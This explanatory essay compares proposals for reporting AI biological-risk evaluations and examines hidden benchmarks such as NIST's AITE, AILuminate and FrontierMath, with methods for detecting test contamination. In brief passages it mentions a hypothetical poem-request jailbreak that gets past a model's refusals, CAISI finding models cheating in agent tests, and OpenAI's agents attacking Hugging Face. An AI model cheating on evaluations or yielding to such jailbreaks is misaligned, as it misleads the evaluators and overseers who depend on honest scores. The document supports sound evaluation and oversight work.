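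The developers' association, a group of outside researchers and Canada's AI safety institute have each proposed rules for reporting biological-risk tests. All three would keep dangerous test questions secret. They disagree about whether to publish the methods testers used to get a model's best performance. Readers need to know those methods to compare two scores properly.

### Public, trusted networks or private

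The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of a test report into three tiers. The Forum drew on discussions with experts and describes the result as the preliminary thinking of its member firms, so the companies that run the tests helped decide what companies should reveal about them.

The Forum wants to avoid both information hazards and "attention hazards", in which a report alerts people to a misuse they had not considered. Under its precautionary rule, developers should share something more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will create neither kind of hazard.

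The public tier includes the research question, the general field, the kind of test, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, a sample question, the main findings and the study's limitations. Outsiders need these to judge whether a result is credible, and the Forum sees little danger in publishing them. Developers can also publish their full methods and results for public benchmarks.

Trusted networks include government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and important suppliers. They may also see detailed methods, a close analysis of the results and the full threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and where the AI would help. This material can help experts improve the tests, but it could also serve as a plan for an attack. For the most serious threats, the Forum would withhold most of the full threat model even from trusted networks.

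The private tier is for people who can act on the information, such as the developer or a national security agency. It covers specific flaws in a model, the data used to train it for biology, and private test questions. A developer may tell more people about a flaw after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### A test about bread

Suppose baking sourdough bread were dangerous, and a developer wanted to know whether its model could teach a beginner to do it. Four professional bakers write 80 questions about loaves that have gone wrong. The model answers 33 correctly when given only the question and one attempt. It answers 50 correctly when the developer gives it a searchable baking manual and lets it write five answers and pick the best. Other bakers average 44. The developer also discovers that the model, which normally refuses to discuss sourdough, will explain everything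 if the user asks for a poem.

| Part of the evaluation | Forum's tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The aim: can the model help a beginner repair a loaf? | Public | Readers need to know what the test measures |
| The model's name and its score of 50 | Public, depending on the result | Others can check or extend the work |
| The other bakers' background and average of 44 | Public | Readers can tell whether 50 is high |
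| One sample question, with the type of flour blacked out | Public | Readers can see how hard the test is |
| The manual and the five attempts | Trusted networks | Bakers could strengthen the model in the same way |
| The stages of baking the model explains best | Trusted networks | Bakers would know what to ask |
| The poem trick | Private | Anyone could use it until the developer fixes it |
| All 80 questions and answers | Private | Together they form a guide to good bread |

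The public would learn that the model beat the bakers, but not that it would have lost to them without the manual and the extra attempts.

### When the result changes the tier

The Forum lists 18 kinds of information and says eight of them may belong in a different tier depending on the test result. If the model had answered only ten of the 80 questions, the developer would probably want to claim that it can't help a beginner. Some experts told the Forum that developers should publish more in such cases. Outsiders need the details to check the claim, and an attacker would gain little from them because they describe a model that fails. If the model does well, the developer may publish little beyond an overall risk level.

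This makes sense because outsiders most need to catch false claims of safety. But if a developer identifies its model whenever a test is reassuring, readers can guess why the name is missing from a later report. The developer also decides whether a result is too dangerous to publish, and may have commercial reasons to withhold a bad one.

The Forum's advice on naming models is also inconsistent. The Forum tells developers to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix it. Elsewhere it tells them not to publish the name if the test found a flaw that could greatly increase biological risk. Both rules apply to a public model with an unfixed flaw of this kind.

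### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and frontier AI companies.

STREAM applies to model reports, also called system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. It has six groups of criteria:

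| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | What score would suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Who wrote the answer key and who checked it |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which tools and prompts the testers used |
| The model's performance | 3 | The average score, with a margin of error |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the test |
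| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. On elicitation, for example, the minimum is a list of the methods used. Full credit requires details such as the token limit, the temperature and, if possible, sample prompts.

The relevance criteria call for developers to explain what a score would mean. In one invented example, a developer agrees with an outside body beforehand that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, because a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that fails the test will very likely fail at the harder task too.

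STREAM grades how completely a developer reports a test, so a poor test could still get full marks. A high score therefore does not mean that the model is safe. The standard also leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, although uplift studies are the most direct measure of how much a model helps a beginner.

### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and those of other developers may well have been worse.

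The summary covers 23 criteria. At least one report fully met 8 of them for at least one test, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. These totals combine the best results from all three reports, and no single test met as many criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

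None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, or a description of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve problems in laboratory procedures. SecureBio created it with support from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Gemini report was the only one to give confidence intervals for this test and the only one to omit human scores.

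A small choice of method can also change how models compare on the virology test. OpenAI used a version with a single correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which a model has to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

With five options, for example, a random guess succeeds one time in five if only one answer is right, but one time in 31 if any combination of answers could be right. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, which would have hidden o3's improvement. SecureBio also used a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not be the only cause. OpenAI disclosed which version it had used but did not explain how this could affect the result. It could not have followed SecureBio's recommended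 method, which came out after the o3 report.

Human scores can change how a reader sees a result. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model.

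Two people working independently did most of the grading, though only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The three authors then settled their disagreements and invited the companies to object. The authors acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. They had also helped write the standard they were applying, so the findings would be more convincing if outsiders replicated them.

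### Reporting in 2026

Neither the tiers nor STREAM appears to have been fully revised by late November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum published several other briefs on biology and AI in the meantime, including one in July 2026 on agents that use biological tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that STREAM excludes randomized controlled trials and offers separate guidance for them.

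The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether a report has a procedure for correcting mistakes after publication. Such a procedure would have helped readers of the updated Kimi K3 assessment.

Some developers now explain more about their tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates public biological tests from private ones, some of which cover work directly related to harmful agents. It also states that the tests do not cover every relevant ability and that scores varied somewhat with the prompt and the tools.

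The developers' risk ratings are still hard to compare because each company defines its own labels. In July 2026, *BioTIER* reported that Anthropic had applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.8 but placed the model below its "CB-2" threshold for help with novel weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its "Critical Capability Level" but at its "alert threshold".

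Regulators have a similar problem even though they receive confidential reports. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological tests are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. It also finds that developers address "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted users more powerful or less restricted versions of a model, less consistently.

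### Canada's default of openness

Canada's AI safety institute wants testers to publish unless there is a good reason not to. In its July 2026 post on the website of ISED, Canada's innovation department, it asks every tester to state at least the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. The Forum's list does not mention conflicts of interest.

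The institute then identifies three kinds of material that testers may need to withhold:

- Datasets with dangerous content, such as detailed answers on how to make a weapon. Testers should instead explain how they made and checked the dataset, and perhaps add some invented examples.
- Adversarial methods, such as jailbreaks that work. The public should get only a general description that does not let readers work out the method.
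- Test questions that developers could train on.

How much testers disclose depends on the audience. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and official testing networks, may get more sensitive details under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the model's weaknesses, so it can fix them.

In the bread example, the developer would receive the exact request for a poem, and the Network's institutes might receive it through a secure channel. The public would learn only that testers had found a way around the model's refusals. The Forum would treat the trick in much the same way.

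### Where the three proposals conflict

| Part of the report | Forum | STREAM | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that may or may not be dangerous | Withhold | Omit, but have an outsider vouch for them | Decide case by case, starting from openness |
| How testers got the most out of the model | Trusted networks | Public, apart from sensitive details | Public, apart from anything that helps attackers |
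| Detailed reading of the results | Trusted networks | Public | Public, as far as is safe |
| Sample question | Public, with dangerous details removed | Public, with much of it blacked out if necessary | Possibly an invented one |

The biggest dispute is over elicitation techniques, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "model enhancements". The Forum argues that publishing them could help attackers misuse a model. But it notes in a footnote that many experts wanted developers to publish them, and that there was not enough agreement to put them in the public tier.

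Suppose a rival developer gives its own model the 80 bread questions, with no manual and one attempt at each, and reports a score of 36. The rival's model may be slightly better than the first model, which scored 33 under the same conditions, but it looks much weaker when compared with the first model's score of 50. If both companies kept strictly to the Forum's tiers, the public could not find out that the rival's model may be better.

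The number of attempts alone can change a score, as it did for the two institutes with the chemistry questions. A reader who doesn't know there were five attempts can't account for them.

The same footnote suggests that developers could compromise by publishing the hours they spent or general principles such as "tool use". Readers would then learn that the first model had help, but not that it had five attempts. The Forum could also reply that experts in trusted networks can make the comparison, but those experts might not be free to publish the details behind their conclusion.

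STREAM's approach seems better, because some elicitation details are more dangerous than others. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning the number of attempts, the token limit or the temperature. The exact wording that defeats a refusal is much more useful, and the choice of a specialised biological tool may be too, since knowing which tool to use can take expertise. Developers could publish the low-risk details and show the others to an outside reviewer.

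### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often rush model reports to meet commercial deadlines. Developers can also easily miss some mistakes in their own tests. For example, an LLM judge may recognise answers from its own family of models and grade them too generously. Readers can suspect this only if the report names the judge.

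In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them, even though one would expect refusals to lower its score. Publishing only one version's score would have hidden this.

Outsiders can also check whether a claim remains true after a model's release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, a change that readers of the launch report alone would have missed.

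SecureBio also publishes how often each model refuses dangerous prompts, so anyone can see which model refuses least. The Forum asks testers not to draw attention to especially vulnerable models. SecureBio's choice is still defensible, because an attacker could find a permissive model by trying several, and a public ranking gives developers a reason to improve.

McCaslin and colleagues also argue that the public should not have to rely on a company's word, citing companies in other industries that gave misleading evidence of safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They do not accuse AI developers of anything similar, and they add that good reports can also prevent needless alarm about a model.

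### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a developer can publish a withheld detail later but cannot take back one that has spread. Publishing too much could also do more harm than withholding too much. Too much secrecy slows research and hides errors, while a single dangerous detail in the wrong hands could contribute to many deaths.

Dangerous knowledge in biology is hard to separate from useful knowledge. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine. A developer therefore can't make a report safe by removing a few obvious topics.

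The Irish Times reports that people who work on biological risks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. It also describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. These cases show that violent groups seek such weapons and use AI, but not that a published test report has helped an attacker.

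Harmless details can also become dangerous when combined. One report might name a model, another might reveal which laboratory problems such models solve best, and a third might describe a type of jailbreak. An attacker who read all three would know more than any one tester meant to reveal.

The case for withholding is weaker for general findings. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have publicly warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. After such a warning, a developer protects very little by hiding that its model did well on a virology test.

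There is a similar debate about biological training data. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported on a paper in the journal Science in which more than 100 researchers proposed limiting access to a small part of new pathogen data and leaving most biological data open. But Jassi Pannu, a co-author, said that no expert-backed framework identifies which datasets are dangerous. Testers lack clear guidance of this kind too, which may explain why the Forum prefers caution.

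### Metadata, blacked-out examples and outside review

Each proposed remedy gives readers some of what they lose when a developer withholds material. Metadata, such as the number of questions and their authors' qualifications, is safe to publish and helps readers judge how carefully the testers worked. In the bread example, readers would learn that four bakers wrote 80 questions, but not that six of the answers were wrong.

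A blacked-out example gives a clearer idea of the test. STREAM's invented sample removes the name of the pathogen, the trait to be changed and roughly 1,000 words of the answer. The remaining text shows what kind of task the model faced, how long an answer had to be and where the question ranked in difficulty, but not whether the answer is correct. Because a developer could choose an unusually reassuring example, STREAM gives full credit only if the report states whether the example is typical.

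Outside reviewers can check more because they see the details missing from the report. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body and that body makes a public statement about them. A statement that the reviewer repeated the test and scored within two points of the developer's result is worth much more than one that only confirms the reviewer received the prompts, provided the reviewer had enough time and independence.

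Britain may soon have a suitable reviewer. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the lab ever vouched for these companies' tests, it would have to show that their money did not influence its judgement.

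### What the companies share with one another

The Forum also runs a channel for its members to share sensitive information. Ten days after issuing the reporting tiers, it announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates to 28 March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that only members could take part at first. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers.

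Companies need such protections because rivals that exchange information can break competition law and may reveal trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind took part in the pilot, according to Frontier Model Forum (May 2026). They may use the information they receive only for safety and security. If one company discovered the poem trick, it could tell the others, who could then test it on their own models and block it.

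The reporting tiers keep specific flaws out of trusted networks, but they allow a developer to share a flaw privately with anyone whose decisions depend on it. If a jailbreak works on several models, the other developers have a good reason to know about it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and advice on how models should respond to prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. It says this has helped companies make their models safer, but outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works because the Forum doesn't say how many items members exchanged or give an example of a flaw fixed as a result.

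The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is still exploring how to share with governments. It worries that companies would share less if they then had to report to a regulator. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator might also want to hear about any flaw serious enough for one company to warn its rivals. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center", an office that pools information about threats.

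The evaluation datasets could also make the companies' results easier to compare, since all the members could test their models on the same biology questions. The companies would first have to agree on prompts, tools and the number of attempts. The public would see the scores only if the companies chose to publish them.

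## Keeping shared test data secret

One organisation can give many developers' models the same test without showing the developers the questions, by keeping the questions and running the models itself. On 27 July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a programme that works this way, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Testers keep biological-risk questions secret partly because the answers are dangerous. NIST's questions are mostly harmless, but a model trained on them could answer from memory.

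MLCommons, a nonprofit association that produces AI benchmarks, keeps some of the test prompts secret in AILuminate, which measures how chatbots respond to hazardous prompts. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, but MLCommons grades their models on a hidden set.

### Data providers and model providers

NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not CAISI, runs AITE. Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models for testing.

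Suppose a hospital has 2,000 unpublished scans and wants to know which model reads them best. It gives NIST the scans, the correct readings and a description of the task. NIST runs the submitted models and sends the hospital the results, so the hospital doesn't have to build a testing system. Each developer learns how its own model and its rivals' models did, but never receives the scans.

According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, anyone who accepts the programme's participation agreement can take part, and a developer can submit any model that works with its software interface. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to test models in the order they arrive. It will choose the first data providers by how easily it can add their tests and how much impact it expects them to have.

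Developers probably can't hide a bad score, because NIST's *AITE Overview* states that results for all submitted systems go online with the name of the submitting organisation. Each entry on the public leaderboard will list the model, dataset, task and metric, along with the score and a measure of its uncertainty.

NIST says it will protect submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", the US category for sensitive but unclassified government information. Yet in the road map, security good enough for operational data in this category is a goal for the finished programme. NIST may mean that it can now protect a hospital's scans but not yet an agency's working files.

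NIST describes the test environment as "sequestered", or isolated. Its launch documents do not specify whether a closed model would run on NIST's machines or stay on the developer's. If it stayed with the developer, NIST would have to send the hidden images there, but the developer may not want to hand over its model. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on a related problem, how to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

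NIST scheduled the first evaluations for August 2026. It plans four phases but has given no dates for the later ones, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the first phase, it will accept very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests that run automatically.

### Three image tests and one example model

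The first three tests on NIST's AITE platform cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None measures whether a model is dangerous, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis". AITE shows how a government body can host secret data, but NIST has not yet used it for a frontier safety test.

NIST had written the specifications for all three tests by the end of May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though PYMNTS connected the launch with that attack.

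By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one model, "Example Model 1", which is open-source and dates from autumn 2025. On all three tests, a lower score is better. The last column gives the score of a model that ignores the images.

| Test | Hidden data | Task | Example Model 1 | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | 641 images | Estimate how likely it is that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 0.27 | 0.22 at most |
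| Human genome | 10,000 images | Decide whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether the frames show an emergency | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The model did worse than guessing on the first two. On quantum dots, a model can do this just by being too confident. NIST (2026) defines the score as an average squared error, so a wrong answer given with near certainty adds far more error than giving each answer a probability of one third.

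The genome result is stranger because the model did worse than chance. Each question has two possible answers, and NIST (2026) scores the model on the average of its two error rates, so lower is better and random guessing would score about 0.50. With 10,000 questions, the published confidence interval runs from 0.549 to 0.572, which rules out bad luck. Reversing every answer would improve the score to 0.44. The model may have misread the images in a consistent way, or the prompt, code or answer key may be faulty. Outsiders can't look for the cause in transcripts, as the institutes did in the 2024 pilot, because the images are secret.

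They can check the scoring rules, though, because NIST published them. In the public safety test, NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency and assumes that one set of frames in 100 shows an emergency. The formula is

score = share of emergencies missed + 1,980 × share of false alarms

The 1,980 is 20 × 99, where 99 is the number of ordinary sets for each emergency. A single false alarm among at most 3,000 sets would add at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied the formula as written, Example Model 1 scored 0.07 by raising no false alarms and missing about 7 per cent of the emergencies.

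These weights are surprising for a test meant to help emergency services. The same specification explains that a slow response can lead to deaths, while a false alarm takes up a dispatcher's time looking at some images. NIST may have swapped the two weights. Anyone can now ask NIST about this without seeing any of the video.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate is closer to a safety test. In June 2026, MLCommons listed version 1.0 of its main safety benchmark, with over 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and MLCommons was still developing support for Chinese and Hindi. Each test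 consists of one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark does not cover harms that develop over a long conversation.

MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to run the test:

| Test | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Grader | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open licence | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request | Open-source | No |
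| Online practice | 12,000 | On request | MLCommons' private grader | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Yes |

The official grader is a group of language models trained to judge whether a reply breaks the benchmark's rules. Because this grader is private, developers practising offline use a different one, and their practice results may not match their official grades.

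MLCommons has contradicted itself about where the demo prompts came from. It calls them a 10 per cent subset of the practice set, but its *Technical Users* calls them a 10 per cent random sample of the official test. The first account is more likely, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential. If the second were true, anyone could have trained a model on 1,200 of the 12,000 official prompts.

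The official grade compares a model with a reference system. If the reference system gives harmful replies to 4 per cent of the prompts, a model is "Good" if its own rate is 2 to 6 per cent, "Very Good" if it is below 2 and "Poor" if it is above 12. To be "Excellent", a model must stay below 0.1 per cent, regardless of the reference system's rate. That would allow at most 11 harmful replies to the 12,000 prompts.

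According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models have been graded "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. MLCommons measures resistance to jailbreaks in a separate benchmark, which was still a draft in June 2026. The draft focuses on open-weight models, which MLCommons does not name in its report.

### How testers detect contamination

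The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for them. Usually only the developer can do this, and a search for exact wording will miss translated or rephrased questions. Many developers have policies against training on test data, but MLCommons (2026) points out that even they find it hard to keep it out of their enormous training sets.

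Benchmark authors can put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then search for the string and remove the files before training. Outsiders can give a model the first part of the string and see whether it supplies the rest. If it does, the model was almost certainly trained on text containing the string, though that text may have been an article about the benchmark rather than the test files. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the questions, because people who copy questions to a website often leave out the string.

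Testers can also give a model the first half of a question and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces arbitrary details from the second half, such as a name and three numbers, it has probably seen the question before. But models don't memorise everything they learn from, so a model that can't reproduce such details may still have learned something from the question.

None of these methods shows how much contamination has raised a score. To find out, testers can compare the model's results on public and hidden questions.

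Suppose a benchmark has 200 public questions, and a model can answer 60 per cent of questions of this kind but has memorised the answers to 40 of the public ones. It gets those 40 right, plus 60 per cent of the other 160, which is 96. Its public score is 136 out of 200, or 68 per cent. On hidden questions of the same difficulty, it should score 60 per cent.

The tester sees only the two scores and has to decide whether the 8-point gap could be luck. The usual formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the public score.

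| Hidden questions | Standard error of the hidden score | Standard error of the gap | The 8-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | √(3.3² + 4.9²) ≈ 5.9 points | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | √(3.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.6 points | 2.2 |

With 100 hidden questions, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 18 per cent of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. With 1,000, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Adding more hidden questions would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 public ones. Even with an unlimited number of hidden questions, the gap would be only 2.4 standard errors.

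The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the hidden questions were harder, a model that had not memorised the public ones would show the same gap. The British institute had this problem with its private cyber tasks in 2024. A tester can compare the sets' difficulty by running a model trained before the public questions appeared. If the old model scores the same on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and memorisation becomes the better explanation for the new model's gap.

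AILuminate is well suited to this comparison. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as MLCommons needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the practice and official sets. If it divided them at random, the two sets should be about equally hard. The sets are also large enough to detect small differences. If a model gave harmful replies to 2 per cent of the practice prompts and 3 per cent of the official ones, with the same grader for both, the gap would be about five standard errors with 12,000 prompts in each set. That would show that some of the model's improvement on the practice prompts didn't carry over to new ones. It would not prove misconduct, because MLCommons offers the practice prompts to help developers improve their models.

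### Errors that outsiders can't find

Vendrow and colleagues could find the faulty arithmetic problems in GSM8K because OpenAI had published the benchmark. When a host keeps its questions secret, only the people it gives access to can find the mistakes.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Specialists wrote the problems and other specialists reviewed them, but many mistakes remained. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected edition of the hardest tier, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. By then, companies and journalists had been quoting FrontierMath scores for a year and a half.

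An error in a problem does not always make the answer wrong, so the old scores may have been off by much less than 42 points. But no outsider could have estimated how far off they were. Very hard problems are also harder to check than school arithmetic, and publishing them would not have attracted thousands of people qualified to check them.

The remedy is for the host to check more and report how it checked. NIST states that four experts independently inspected all the labelled diagrams behind the quantum dot test. For the genome test, NIST built on a method that earlier work had validated, and an expert spot-checked the data. A reader can reasonably trust the quantum dot labels more than the genome labels without seeing either set.

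MLCommons has to consider the grader as well as the prompts. It cites Messing (2026), which found that disagreement between graders over particular prompts accounts for 44 to 61 per cent of the variation in safety scores. MLCommons plans to send prompts to qualified people when its grader's verdict is uncertain, and to report the share of prompts in each hazard category that people have checked. It argues against quietly dropping prompts with uncertain verdicts, as other benchmarks often do, because they often test the most important boundaries.

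### Who gets to see the questions

The most serious dispute over FrontierMath was about OpenAI's access to it. OpenAI had commissioned about 300 of the problems, but Epoch AI did not mention this when it released the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 per cent, far more than any earlier model. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. It said its agreement with OpenAI had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

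OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke this promise. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing prompts and settings that suit the questions, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have that chance. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent. Epoch thought the difference might be because OpenAI had used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

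As a safeguard, Epoch withheld about 50 problems from OpenAI so that it could compare scores on those with scores on the problems OpenAI had seen. This was sensible, but 50 problems were too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that scores about 25 per cent, the gap between scores on 250 seen problems and 50 unseen ones would have a standard error of 6.7 points. OpenAI could therefore have gained ten points from its access without the comparison clearly showing it.

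NIST presents itself as a neutral third party, and AITE has an advantage over FrontierMath because the company that submits a model does not own the data. However, the published rules do not bar an organisation from joining as both a data provider and a model provider. If a developer did so, NIST could flag the model's result on the developer's own dataset or leave that result off the leaderboard.

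A host can also expose questions by using them. Most closed models run on their developers' servers, so each official test sends the hidden questions to the company being tested. Thousands of hazardous prompts from one account would also set off the developers' systems for detecting abuse, so MLCommons makes agreements with developers that let it send the prompts through approved channels. The developer then knows which traffic is the test, and a dishonest one could store the prompts or apply stricter safeguards to that channel. MLCommons has to rely on the agreements to prevent this. A host that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to send the prompts to anyone.

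Even if the questions stay secret, the scores reveal some information about the test. Suppose a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest. Because the developer used the hidden test to choose the model, the winning score will be partly luck, just as it would be for a prompt tuned and scored on the same questions. The host can limit the number of submissions or keep a second hidden set for the final score.

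Secrecy only protects a test against models seeing the questions or answers in advance. CAISI has found models cheating in tests of AI agents, so a host also has to check how a model reached its result.

### Replacing worn-out questions

A hidden benchmark stays useful longer than a public one. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks on 57 ways they can fail. Among 26 AI benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to decline, and during 2026 it has been building a system to replace prompts as they become less useful.

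MLCommons will watch for prompts that no longer distinguish between models, for instance because every model handles them safely. It plans to identify them with item response theory, a method that examiners use for standardised tests such as the American SAT and that resembles the mixed model in NIST's statistical report. MLCommons will replace these prompts with others from a reserve, check that the new set still covers all 12 hazards at a suitable range of difficulty, and ask its contributors to fill any gaps.

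Replacing prompts makes old and new scores harder to compare. If a model gave harmful replies to 3 per cent of the prompts last year and 4 per cent this year, the model may have become less safe or the prompts may have become harder. AILuminate's relative grades reduce this problem because MLCommons can run the reference system on the new prompts too. If the reference system's rate also rises by a third, from 6 to 8 per cent, the model's grade stays the same. The "Excellent" grade, however, has an absolute limit of 0.1 per cent, so a model could lose it because the new prompts are harder.

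The replacement system also needs many more people to write prompts. Contracted suppliers wrote the first ones, but MLCommons now wants contributions from its own staff, hired specialists, vetted members of the public and volunteers from its member organisations. More varied authors should produce more natural prompts. They also create a new risk of leaks, because part of the MLCommons community comes from industry, and a developer's employee could write hidden prompts that are later used to test the developer's own model. MLCommons plans to record who wrote every prompt, when and why. It could then leave out prompts written by a company's employees when it grades that company's model.
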